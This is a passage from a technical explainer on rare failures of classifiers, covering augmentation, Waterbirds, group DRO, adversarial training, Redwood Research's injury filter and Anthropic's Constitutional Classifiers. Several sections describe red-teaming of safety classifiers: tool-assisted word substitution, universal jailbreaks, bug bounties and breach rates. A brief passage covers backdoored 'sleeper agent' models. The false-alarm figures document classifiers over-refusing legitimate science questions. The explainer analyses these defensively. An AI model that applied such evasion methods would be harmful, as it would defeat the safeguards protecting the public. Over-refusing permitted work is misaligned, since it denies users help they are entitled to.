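and a hundred copies of nothing are still nothing. Even a 95% chance of at least one example takes about three million images. Both calculations assume independent images. Neighbouring frames of a video are not independent, so real datasets usually contain fewer distinct situations than their size suggests.

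What augmentation can add depends on what the developer already knows. A horse is still a horse when mirrored, so ten horses facing left can become ten facing right. Mirroring can't produce a horse that is lying down. But a known symmetry can turn common images into rare ones. If a dataset has thousands of cows facing right and few or none facing left, mirroring adds thousands that face left.

### How augmentation can help a network learn a rare feature

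In *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation*, Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar (2022) prove that this kind of augmentation can lead a classifier to learn a rare feature when it would otherwise memorise the examples that contain it. In their model, each input consists of several patches. One patch contains one of K features, which indicates the label, and another contains strong random noise unique to that input. One feature is common and the others are rare.

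A network can fit a training example by learning its feature or by memorising its noise. Learning the feature helps with every example that shares it, so training does this faster when there are more of them. Memorising the noise helps with only one example, but the noise is strong and therefore easy to pick up. Ignoring constants, the network learns feature k first if

$$n\rho_k > \sigma^q$$

where n is the number of training examples, $\rho_k$ is the share that contain the feature, σ is the strength of the noise, and q is an exponent of at least 3 that depends on the network's design. With q = 3 and σ = 5, a feature needs well over 125 examples. In a training set of 10,000, a feature with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 has only ten. The network memorises those ten and can only guess on new inputs of the same kind. It gets every training example right, but its error rate on new inputs is at least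 about half the combined share of the rare features.

Suppose the developer has transformations that turn each feature into each of the others. Every feature then appears in 10,000 examples, the network learns them all, and the error rate drops almost to zero. The proof covers a small network with an unusual activation function, trained for a specific length of time on inputs with very many dimensions. In practice, the need for suitable transformations is a bigger restriction. Mirroring changes which way a cow faces, but no simple transformation turns pictures of a common disease into pictures of a rare one.

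An experiment by Shen and colleagues also suggests that collecting more data from the usual source may not help. They made small artificial images in which the informative pixel could be in any of 15 positions. They started with a balanced training set and added correctly labelled examples, all with the pixel in the same position. Accuracy on a balanced test set stayed the same or fell, unless the noise was very strong.

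In another experiment, on CIFAR-10, an altered copy of a photograph was nearly as useful as a new photograph when at least half of the 50,000 training images were distinct. That result concerns average accuracy on ten common kinds of object, so it gives no reason to think that 1,000 altered copies made from ten photographs of horses would be nearly as useful as 1,000 different photographs of horses.

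### Spurious features and the Waterbirds dataset

Rare inputs are especially difficult when they contradict a pattern that holds for common ones. A spurious feature is one that tends to occur with a label in the training data but doesn't determine the correct label. For example, most photographs of cows contain grass, so a network that relies on grass to recognize cows will do well on most of them and badly on a cow in a desert.

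The standard test for this is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of land or water. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, list the number of training images in each group:

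| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The background matches the bird in 95% of these images. Sagawa and colleagues found that an ordinary network classified every training image correctly and averaged 97.3% accuracy on new images drawn in the same proportions, but only 60.0% on the worst group. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, so a 40% error rate on them would add less than half a percentage point to the average error rate.

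### Adversarial training can increase reliance on backgrounds

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, found that adversarial training can make a network less accurate on rare groups, even though it reduces the network's reliance on weak, fragile evidence. They analyse linear regression, where the prediction is a weighted sum of features.

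Suppose a core feature determines the answer and a spurious feature nearly always has the same value. One model gives the core feature a weight of 1 and ignores the spurious one, while another gives each feature a weight of 0.5. Their predictions are the same on typical inputs. If an attacker can change the input by a total length of ε (an ℓ2 limit), they can shift the first model's prediction by ε but the second's by only 0.71ε, because they have to divide the change between two features. Adversarial training therefore favours the second model, which goes wrong when the features disagree.

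The usual CIFAR-10 limit instead applies to each number separately (an ℓ∞ limit). The attacker can then change both features by ε at once, so using both gives no protection. The spurious feature helps only if its values are larger than the core feature's. If they are three times as large, a weight of one third on the spurious feature alone gives the same prediction, and an attack shifts that prediction by only ε/3.

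Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 adversarially trained ImageNet networks, ten with an ℓ2 limit and ten with an ℓ∞ limit. For Waterbirds, they kept each network's features fixed, trained a new final layer, and measured how much accuracy dropped from birds on their usual background to birds on the other one. The drop was larger than for an ordinary network of the same design in all ten ℓ2 networks, but in only six of the ℓ∞ networks. On ImageNet-9, which swaps the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs, the counts were nine and five. So the evidence of harm is strong for ℓ2 limits and weak for ℓ∞ limits.

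The adversarially trained networks also did worse on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in people's homes, than their lower ordinary accuracy would predict. They showed no such extra loss on ImageNet-C, whose corruptions leave the background in place. This fits the explanation, but ObjectNet also changes the angle and rotation of objects, so backgrounds may be only part of the cause.

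Relying on a spurious feature can improve a robustness score. In one experiment, giving CIFAR-10 images a faint tint that usually matched the label raised accuracy under attack, as long as the test images had the same tint pattern. A benchmark whose test images share the training set's correlations may therefore give higher scores to networks that use them.

### When adversarial training helps instead

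Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, looked for conditions that turn the harm into a benefit. They modeled each input as a core feature and a spurious feature and varied two properties of the data.

The first is separability, or how easily a feature alone separates the two classes. For a single number with average μ in one class, −μ in the other, and noise of standard deviation σ, it is

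$$m = \frac{\mu^2}{\sigma^2}$$

A feature with m = 1 gives the wrong answer on about 16% of inputs, and one with m = 4 on about 2%. The second property is the degree of bias, the share of training examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. It is 95% in Waterbirds, and 50% would mean no bias.

The analysis fits a linear classifier, uses it to attack the training data, and fits a second classifier to the attacked data. It then compares the two classifiers on a test set in which all groups are equally common. With severe bias, both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks lowered accuracy when the spurious feature was easier to separate than the core feature, and ℓ∞ attacks raised it only when the core feature was easier. With moderate bias, ℓ∞ attacks raised accuracy across a wide range of separability. ℓ2 attacks gave no consistent benefit.

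A rough calculation suggests why the bias matters. Suppose the core feature averages 1 in the direction of the correct label, and the spurious feature averages 2 when it agrees with the label and −2 when it doesn't. With a bias of 95%, the spurious feature agrees with the label in 95% of examples and averages 1.8. An attack that takes 0.3 from each feature leaves the spurious feature with 83% of its strength and the core feature with 70%. With a bias of 70%, the spurious feature averages 0.8, and the same attack leaves it with 63%. The attack then weakens the spurious feature proportionally more than the core feature, so training on attacked data shifts weight to the core feature.

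Wang, Pan and Wang tested their predictions only on artificial data with two numbers per input, and they note that separability is hard to measure in real images. In Waterbirds, the bias is severe and the background is probably easier to learn than the bird, so the theory predicts harm, which is what happened with the ℓ2 networks. The analysis also averages accuracy over groups, so accuracy can rise without improving for the worst group.

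### Hard classes lose the most

Adversarial training can also treat classes unequally when all of them have the same number of examples. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, compared the error rates of an ordinary and an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class:

| Class | Ordinary training, no attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, under attack |
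|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

The ordinary network misclassified every attacked image in these classes, so adversarial training improved accuracy under attack for all of them, but far more for cars than for cats. After adversarial training, at least 23 in every 100 unaltered cat images went from right to wrong. The error rates on unaltered cat and car images both roughly tripled, but the cat rate rose by more percentage points because it started higher.

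Xu and colleagues also prove that the gap is not simply a side effect of lower average accuracy. For example, suppose two classes of numbers are centred on −2 and 2, with standard deviations of 1 and 2. The second class is harder to classify because it is more spread out. The best ordinary classifier puts the boundary at −0.34 and gets 4.8% of the easy class and 12.1% of the hard class wrong. If an attacker can move each number by up to 1, the classifier that does best under attack puts the boundary at 0.24. On unaltered inputs, its error rate is 1.3% for the easy class and 18.9% for the hard one. The average error rises only from 8.5% to 10.1% because the drop in the easy class's errors partly offsets the rise in the hard class's.

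*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) also found that adversarial training seemed to widen the gaps between classes, and attributed them partly to classes having similar features. According to the review in *GF-Score* (2026), later work showed that vulnerability varies between classes systematically rather than randomly. The gaps are therefore better evidence of the method's effects than differences on single images, many of which change when a network is retrained.

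Developers can reduce the gaps between classes by giving the worst classes more weight or by training them against larger attacks. Xu and colleagues combined the two methods and lowered the worst class's error rate from 33.8% to 26.8% on unaltered images and from 82.7% to 69.5% under attack. The average error rate on unaltered images rose from 15.5% to 17.0%. Reweighting alone gave the worst class a lower error rate than the combination on unaltered images (22.5%) but a higher one under attack (73.3%). Both methods need class labels, which the training set already has, and a validation set large enough to show which classes have high error rates.

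### Adversarial training on long-tailed data

Most real collections are long-tailed, meaning a few "head" classes have many examples and many "tail" classes have few. *Confusion-Geometry Rebalancing for Long-Tailed Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Min and colleagues, 2026) describes a double imbalance, in which head classes dominate the training objective because they have more examples, and the search for harmful alterations may increase that bias.

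*Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports that adversarial training can leave tail classes less robust than ordinary training does. This is surprising because ordinary networks usually have very little robustness to lose, but it fits the earlier finding that adversarial training on a few dozen bird photographs lowered robust accuracy. The paper also reports that an adversarially trained network was more robust on tail classes when trained on a balanced dataset than on the full long-tailed one. As in the experiment with the 15 pixel positions, extra examples of common kinds seem to have hurt the rare ones. The paper's remedy is to use the network trained on balanced data as a teacher for the final one.

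Other recent remedies change the attack or the loss. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, adjust the training perturbations to counter class imbalance as well as attacks. Zhao and colleagues regularly check which classes the network confuses under attack and push those classes apart. Both teams report consistent gains in robustness over existing methods.

Overall robust accuracy can hide poor robustness on rare classes. Suppose half the classes are head classes, which supply 95% of the test images and have a robust accuracy of 60%, and the other half are tail classes, with a robust accuracy of 10%. Overall robust accuracy is 57.5%, but the average over classes is 35%. *TAET* (2025) argues for reporting the class average, because much of the work on long-tailed robustness still reports only overall accuracy.

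### Training on the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) is the most direct remedy for a known rare group. It minimises the loss of whichever labelled group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in group g. A group of 56 images then counts as much as a group of 3,498 whenever it is the worst one.

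In the experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, group DRO at first helped much less than expected. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with both ordinary training and group DRO. Large networks can fit every training example, so ordinary training already brings the worst group's loss close to zero and leaves group DRO almost nothing to reduce. The errors come from poor generalisation, which the training loss doesn't measure.

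The method worked when they kept the network from fitting the training set perfectly, either by stopping early or by penalising large parameters. With early stopping, the results were:

| Dataset | Smallest group | Ordinary training, average | Ordinary training, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
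| CelebA (hair colour) | 1,387 of 162,770 | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | 1,521 of 206,175 | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

The ordinary networks in this table were trained without early stopping. With early stopping, ordinary training had far lower worst-group accuracy, at 6.7% on Waterbirds and 25.0% on CelebA, so comparing both methods with early stopping would exaggerate the gain.

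The gains on rare groups are large, but the classifier also gets some inputs wrong that it used to get right. With groups in their original proportions, average accuracy on Waterbirds fell by 4.1 points, so at least 4 in every 100 inputs went from right to wrong. With a strong penalty on large parameters instead of early stopping, the average fell by only 0.7 points and worst-group accuracy was 84.6%. Someone who cares about the rare group would probably accept either loss in average accuracy.

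### When the rare group is missing altogether

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and it needs examples. Roder and Schweighofer tested what happens without the examples by removing all 240 Waterbirds images in which the bird and background disagree. They compared worst-group accuracy with and without those images:

| Method | What the developer must identify | With minority groups | Without them |
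|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nothing | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Heavy augmentation (Mixup, CutMix, colour changes) | Nothing | 74.3% | 15.9% |
| Group DRO | The group of every training image | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| Retraining the last layer | A set with equal numbers from each group | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Background swapping | The rough position of the bird in 287 images | about 93% | 92.2% |

Without the minority groups, the background predicts the label perfectly in training. A network that uses only the background has a low loss on both remaining groups, so group DRO does not favor one that uses the birds. Generic augmentation made the results worse, and Roder and Schweighofer suggest that it strengthened the network's reliance on backgrounds.

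Background swapping supplies the missing combinations of bird and background. A small network, trained on the 287 images, finds the bird in all the remaining training images. The program cuts out each bird, fills the hole, and pastes birds onto randomly chosen backgrounds. Filling the hole with a generative model raised worst-group accuracy only about 2 points more than simple methods such as using the average pixel value. So the gain comes mainly from recombining birds and backgrounds, and depends little on the quality of the generator.

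Here, augmentation clearly fixed errors on a kind of input that the training data lacked. It worked because the developers knew the background was irrelevant and could separate it from the bird. Swapping backgrounds would not have removed a misleading feature such as the bird's posture.

Large pretrained models still have this problem. CLIP, used without further training, had a worst-group accuracy of 31.5% on Waterbirds. Qwen3-VL, a more recent model that takes text and images, reached 70.6% when instructed to ignore the background, and much less without that instruction.

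### Remedies without group labels

Developers often don't know which groups a classifier will do badly on. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts remedies by the group labels they require. Group DRO needs labels for the training set. Just Train Twice (JTT) needs them only for a validation set. It trains a second network with extra weight on the examples that the first got wrong. Other methods need no group labels. GEORGE, for example, clusters a network's features and treats the clusters as groups.

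Methods that don't use group labels can still help considerably. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) includes results for LfF, which trains one network to exaggerate a bias and uses it to steer a second network away from that bias. On Waterbirds, LfF raised worst-group accuracy from 64.9% to 79.1%. When the background always matched the bird in training, LfF raised it from 46.4% to 61.5%, which left more than a third of the worst group misclassified.

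The gains were smaller in a recent test on text. *AIA²* (Rao, Han and Huang, 2026) clusters training texts by their meaning and by the classifier's predictions, finds labels that are scarce within a cluster, and has a language model rewrite the hardest examples with those labels. Across five datasets, the worst group's score was 0.3 to 1.5 points higher than with the best competing method. On a set of business reviews, group DRO scored 76.7% on the worst group despite using group labels, below the 78.4% of a simpler method that just puts more weight on hard examples.

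Group labels can also be too coarse. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of bird species within the Waterbirds minority group and found that most methods' worst-group accuracy dropped notably. A method can do well on "waterbirds on land" as a whole and still fail on a species that is rare within that group.

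Results also vary a lot with the setup. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026), the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training ranged from 20% to 84%, and the averages for robust methods ranged from 63% to 95%. The main analysis leaves out 33 of 200 runs because their worst-group accuracy fell below a floor set for each training method, which probably makes the methods look more dependable than they are.

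### Collecting and generating rare examples

If developers know where a classifier fails, they can collect more examples of that kind. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) tested this on CelebA, where its search had found that a hair-colour classifier did badly on blond men. Adding photographs of blond men to the training set improved accuracy more than adding the same number of random photographs, especially for the worst group. Choosing the new photographs, however, required labels for hair colour and sex.

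When real examples are too scarce, developers can generate synthetic ones. *Synthetic Data Generation for Long-Tail Medical Image Classification* (2026) trains a diffusion model to redraw the skin lesion in an existing photograph while keeping the surrounding skin, and generates enough images to bring each rare class up to the size of the largest. A filter then discards images that look too unlike the real ones. This removes bad images, but it may also remove realistic images of unusual lesions, which are the most likely to add new information.

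Generators trained on long-tailed data also do poorly on rare classes. *Contrastive Conditional-Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model* (2025) found that a standard diffusion model's images of tail classes mostly clustered around the training images. For two classes, pretzels and oranges, the model failed to produce images that matched the class. The paper's modified training method gave more varied images. Developers can also start with a generator already trained on a much larger collection, as *Synthetic Data Augmentation using Pre-trained Diffusion Models for Long-tailed Food Image Classification* (2025) does for food. This can add variation that the developer's own dataset lacks, if the larger collection contains it.

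*SafeFix* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) finds a classifier's failures and generates training images to address them. A vision-language model proposes attributes, such as hair colour, and another model records their values for each image. The program flags values that are both rare and associated with low accuracy, so the developer doesn't have to name the rare group in advance. It then edits existing training photographs to have those values, for example by turning black hair red, and a vision-language model checks that each edit worked and that the original label still applies.

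Xu, Zhang and colleagues note that earlier repairs of this kind could introduce new errors, and report that theirs fixes rare failures without doing so. Overall accuracy and accuracy on the rare groups aren't enough to establish that the repair introduces no new errors.

The program also has to detect a failure before it can repair it. *SafeFix* uses 20,000 validation images for CelebA. An attribute found in 1 in 100,000 images would be missing from a set that size 82% of the time, and one example would not be enough to tell whether the classifier handles the attribute badly.

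## People attacking a retrained text classifier

Developers can also pay people to look for rare failures. This is especially useful for text, because no simple limit on changes, like the one on pixel values, covers all the ways to write the same thing. In 2022, Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried this on a filter for stories. They used the term "adversarial training" more broadly than image researchers do, because their attackers could write any text they liked. The texts that fooled the classifier went into its next training set, with labels from other people.

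### A filter for injuries in stories

The system takes three sentences from a story and adds one more, which must not introduce a physical injury to any character. A language model proposes the sentence, and a classifier scores it from 0 to 1 for injury. If the score is above a threshold, the system throws the sentence away and tries another. The team picked this task because people can recognise an injury without special training. The team treated every injury that got past the classifier as if it were a catastrophe.

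The classifier was a fairly small language model, DeBERTa V3, with 304 million parameters. Its training set had 166,210 "snippets", each containing three sentences of fan fiction and a proposed fourth. Contractors labelled about 10% of them injurious. They could also answer "Unsure", which counted as injurious in training.

Three rounds of attack followed. In the first, contractors wrote injurious snippets by hand and could submit any that scored below 0.05, which gave 1,492 snippets for training. In the second, GPT-3, a much larger language model, reworded the handwritten snippets, and the team kept the versions the classifier labeled safe, which added 12,514. In the third, contractors rewrote snippets with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements, ranked by how much each would lower the score. This added 4,904.

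The rewording is a form of data augmentation, and it shows the risk of copying the original snippet's label to the reworded version. The team instructed GPT-3 to preserve any injury, but contractors judged only 21% of the reworded snippets injurious, compared with 46% of the handwritten ones. Selection probably explains part of the drop, because a version that had lost its injury was more likely to get past the classifier. People relabeled every reworded snippet, so these changes did not put wrong labels into the training set.

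They then trained four classifiers, starting with a baseline and adding the data from one more round each time. For each adversarial snippet they added, they removed a random fan-fiction snippet, so every training set had 166,210 snippets. Any difference between the classifiers therefore comes from the kind of data, not the amount. About 11% of the snippets in the final classifier's training set came from attacks.

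### Twice as long to find a failure

With the tool, contractors needed an average of 13 minutes to find a failure in the baseline and 26 minutes to find one in the final classifier. Without it, they needed 20 and 44 minutes. The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap in either comparison, so the increases are very unlikely to be due to chance. Still, a contractor with the tool could find about two failures an hour in the final classifier, so the added difficulty would not stop a determined attacker.

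In a larger experiment, contractors attacked all four classifiers with the tool over 14 days. The team assigned each contractor a classifier at random each day, without saying which one it was, and had other people label the results. Failures took longer to find after adversarial training and tended to be less flagrant.

On ordinary snippets, adversarial training made little difference:

| Classifier | Missed injuries, of 2,447 | Harmless snippets rejected | Prompts with no accepted sentence, of 5,000 |
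|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 25.5% | 4 |
| With handwritten attacks | 3 | 27.0% | 3 |
| With reworded attacks as well | 2 | 27.8% | 9 |
| Final, with tool-assisted attacks as well | 2 | 24.5% | 13 |

The baseline already missed almost no injurious snippets, mainly because the team set the threshold at only about 0.002. The filters treated any snippet scoring above that as injurious, so they also rejected about a quarter of harmless snippets. This does little harm in a story, where another sentence can usually replace the rejected one. Raters preferred the filtered sentences to unfiltered ones about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

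A difference between two and three misses is almost no evidence that the classifiers differ. The team also compared them at higher thresholds, where misses are more common, and found no meaningful difference there either. So there is little sign that adversarial training made the classifier better or worse at detecting ordinary injuries.

The list of missed snippets shows that one error replaced another. The baseline and the final classifier each missed two injuries, one of which they had in common. The final classifier caught the baseline's other miss, a remark implying that a character had died, which the researchers considered clearly injurious. But it missed a snippet that the baseline had caught, in which someone tells a character that he "didn't look so good" the last time they met. The researchers thought this probably implied an injury or illness, though he might just have been drunk.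 By their judgement, the new error was less serious than the one it replaced.

The false alarms give clearer evidence of movement. At the same threshold, the classifier trained with reworded attacks rejected 2.3 percentage points more of the harmless snippets than the baseline did. The test set had about 97,600 harmless snippets, so at least 2,200 must have gone from being correctly accepted to being wrongly rejected. The tool-assisted data then brought the false-alarm rate slightly below the baseline's.

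### Were the remaining failures old or new?

Ziegler and colleagues also tested each classifier on the attacks aimed at the other three. The later classifiers resisted most of the attacks that had fooled earlier ones, so adversarial training had fixed many failures. Most of the attacks that fooled later classifiers also fooled the earlier ones.

If an attack fools both the baseline and the final classifier, retraining didn't introduce that error. If most of the attacks on the final classifier are of this kind, the inputs it still gets wrong are mostly ones the baseline also got wrong. This is more convincing because the tool ranked replacement words by their effect on the score of the classifier under attack, so it should have been good at finding weaknesses specific to that classifier.

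But the result depends on which failures the contractors looked for. According to Redwood Research, many of them found simple tactics and used them repeatedly. People who use the same few tactics on every classifier will tend to find the failures that all the classifiers share. A new weakness elsewhere would not show up in the comparison.

The result is also a proportion, so it doesn't show how large the set of new errors is. If 100 attacks fool the final classifier and 90 of them also fool the baseline, the other ten are new errors, but the comparison doesn't measure how often texts like them occur. Some new errors are likely anyway, since retraining alone changes which images an image classifier gets wrong.

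The labels add another uncertainty. Contractors had instructions to push the score as low as possible while keeping the snippet injurious, so they wrote many borderline cases. Because of a misunderstanding with the labelling company, labellers for the final test had no "Unsure" option, and many doubtful snippets were labelled "injurious". Every version of the classifier may miss a text that only hints at an injury, and it is debatable whether that is an error. Such texts would make the remaining failures seem to predate the retraining, even if the retraining had created some new and more obvious ones.

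Researchers found more obvious failures. Using the same tool, one of them took about an hour to get the classifier to accept a sentence that said outright that a character's heart exploded and he died instantly. After publication, a researcher found a similar example in about 40 minutes. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of being injurious, below even its very strict threshold. Redwood Research does not report whether the baseline also missed this example, so the failure may or may not predate the retraining. Either way, the contractors' attacks made the remaining failures look less serious than they were.

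### The team's second thoughts

A few months later, Daniel Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022), said in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the tone of the team's original announcement had been "too positive". The team had wanted a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, and the classifier had fallen well short of that.

The follow-up reports that, with an ordinary threshold of 0.5, the classifier would have called more than 99% of the tool-assisted snippets in the validation set safe, although contractors had labelled about two thirds of them injurious. Training seems to have raised the scores of many such snippets just enough to cross a threshold of 0.002, without teaching the classifier to recognise the injuries in them. The training would probably have helped much less if rejecting a quarter of harmless inputs had been unacceptable.

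Redwood Research suspects that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognize signs of the attacks, such as the odd phrasing that results from replacing many words one at a time. It would then be more likely to flag texts that look like attacks, but no better at detecting injuries described in normal prose. This would also explain why the ordinary misses didn't change. The longer attack times without the tool don't rule out this explanation, because the training data included handwritten attacks.

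In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues reported a related problem with a backdoor, a behaviour they had deliberately trained into a language model and tied to a particular trigger. Adversarial training failed to remove the backdoor and could instead teach the model to recognise the trigger more precisely. A classifier's ordinary errors are different because they come from gaps in what it has learned.

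These results don't rule out the approach, because the classifier was small and the team updated it only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks. Redwood Research thinks frequent updates would have forced contractors to find new tactics, and that paying for the most flagrant failures would have produced better training data.

### Safety classifiers for language models

AI companies now use text classifiers to stop chatbots from helping people make weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Anthropic with one classifier for users' requests and another for the chatbot's answers. The main threat is a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field.

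Nearly all the harmful training examples are artificial. The developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and a language model generates requests and answers of each kind. Augmentation then produces more examples by translating these, rewording them and applying known styles of attack. More types of augmentation generally made the classifiers more robust.

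Including generated examples of permitted content also improved robustness, by over 40%. They help because the developers choose a threshold that keeps false alarms below a limit. If a classifier confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry, they have to raise the threshold, and more harmful requests get through. But the generated labels were not always reliable. For one version, the team left out examples from an automated attack program because the supposedly harmless ones were too similar to forbidden content.

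A filter of this kind can only block answers, so adding one to a chatbot can shrink the set of harmful requests that succeed but can't add to it. The only new errors it causes are false alarms, where it blocks a harmless answer.

An early prototype raised many false alarms, refusing about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. But false alarms were much more common on specialists' questions. The classifiers wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Advanced chemistry is so rare in ordinary traffic that this hardly affects the overall refusal rate. Larger classifiers had fewer of these false alarms at the same level of robustness, so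 part of the problem seems to be that small ones aren't good enough at chemistry.

The later version blocked 95% of 5,681 automated attacks, compared with 14% for the chatbot without classifiers. All the attacks used styles or text alterations that the training augmentation had left out. This is good evidence that the training carried over to unfamiliar attacks, as varied augmentation did to some extent for image corruptions. The 95% figure may be slightly high, because the developers set the thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their own jailbreak dataset. The attacks also all concerned the same ten questions.

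About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. None of them got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The prototype's very high refusal rate must have contributed to this. When the team replayed a sample of these attacks against improved classifiers with a refusal rate of about 1.7%, even fewer succeeded. But the participants had designed their attacks for the prototype, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the replay result may not be representative.

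### A more robust successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's next system. A linear probe first screens the traffic using the chatbot's internal activity, which takes much less computation than running the main classifier. It passes on only about 5.5% of the traffic to the main classifier, which evaluates each answer together with the request that led to it. The system then uses both scores to determine whether to block the answer.

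People attacked four versions. In the table, a method counts as a serious breach if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions and each answer was at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| Version | Serious breaches | Attack queries | Breaches per million queries | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Request and answer read together | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
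| Two stages, without the probe | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final, with the probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The breach rate fell by almost three quarters, but the counts are small. If the final version were no better than the first generation and breaches occurred independently, there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing at most one breach in its 198,000 queries. The versions also protected different chatbots, and the questions and rewards changed over time. The results suggest an improvement, but its size is very uncertain.

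Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05% for the final system. The first-generation system that people attacked for the new paper refused only 0.073% of traffic, so refusals fell by about a third compared with that system.

Adding the probe raised the refusal rate from 0.036% to 0.050%. If the two figures describe similar traffic, at least 14 in every 100,000 requests were newly refused, some of them perhaps rightly. Some may have been science questions, since the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the other classifiers did when Cunningham and colleagues set them all to the same overall refusal rate. The other classifiers' mistakes overlapped more with each other than with the probe's, which is why combining the probe with one of them caught more attacks than either alone.

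Attackers in a bug bounty found one universal jailbreak for the first generation. Paid participants found none for the two-stage version in 569,000 queries, but experts outside the paid programme found some. As with the injury classifier, the result depended heavily on who was attacking.

Cunningham and colleagues report a separate breach rate for each version. These rates don't show whether a newer version lets through attacks that an older one would have stopped. Developers could check this by running every successful attack against all the versions, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Sharma and colleagues similarly recommend regression tests to catch a new system that looks better overall but has become more vulnerable to one type of attack.

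## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test set

Attacks can show that a classifier fails on some inputs, but not how often it fails in ordinary use. Measuring the failure rate requires a random sample of inputs, which must be very large if failures are rare.

### What a test without errors proves

Suppose a classifier makes no errors on n inputs, each an independent draw from the distribution it will meet in use. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95% confidence limit is the rate at which that chance is only 5%:

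$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A test with 3,000 inputs and no errors only puts the rate below about 1 in 1,000.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to benchmarks of harmful requests. If a language model gives no harmful answer to 520 prompts, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%. With 2,100 prompts, the size of the largest benchmark covered, the limit is 0.14%. A model that answers harmfully once in 1,000 prompts would give no harmful answer to the 313 prompts of the StrongREJECT benchmark 73% of the time.

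Some uses need far lower failure rates. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes a car company for which one at-fault accident outweighs 100 million miles of good driving. By the rule of three, the car would have to drive 300 million miles without such an accident before the company could be confident that the car was worth using.

The rule also requires independent trials. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calculates that software for reading financial documents must read 2,995 critical fields without an error to get the limit below 0.1%. This assumes that the fields are independent, which ten fields on the same blurred page are not. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results in AI developers' reports and found that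 they came from different kinds of trials. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, while an Anthropic result counted tasks on which the model had 30 attempts each. A reported 0% is even less informative without the number of trials, because it could mean any rate below 1 in 2,000 if the developer rounds to one decimal place.

### Telling one small rate from another

Showing that a rare failure has become rarer takes even more data than putting a limit on it. For a comparison at the usual 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each model needs about

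$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(p_1 + p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

labelled inputs, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two error rates. For rates of 1 and 2 in 100,000, that is 7.85 × 0.00003 / 0.00001², or about 2.4 million per model. In samples of that size, one would expect about 24 errors from the better model and 47 from the worse one. The gap is about 2.8 times its standard deviation, just enough for the test to detect it four times in five.

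The same problem affects the injury classifiers that Ziegler and colleagues tested on 2,447 injurious snippets. These are the exact 95% intervals for the two results they observed:

| Missed injuries | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2,447 | 0.082% | 0.010% to 0.295% |
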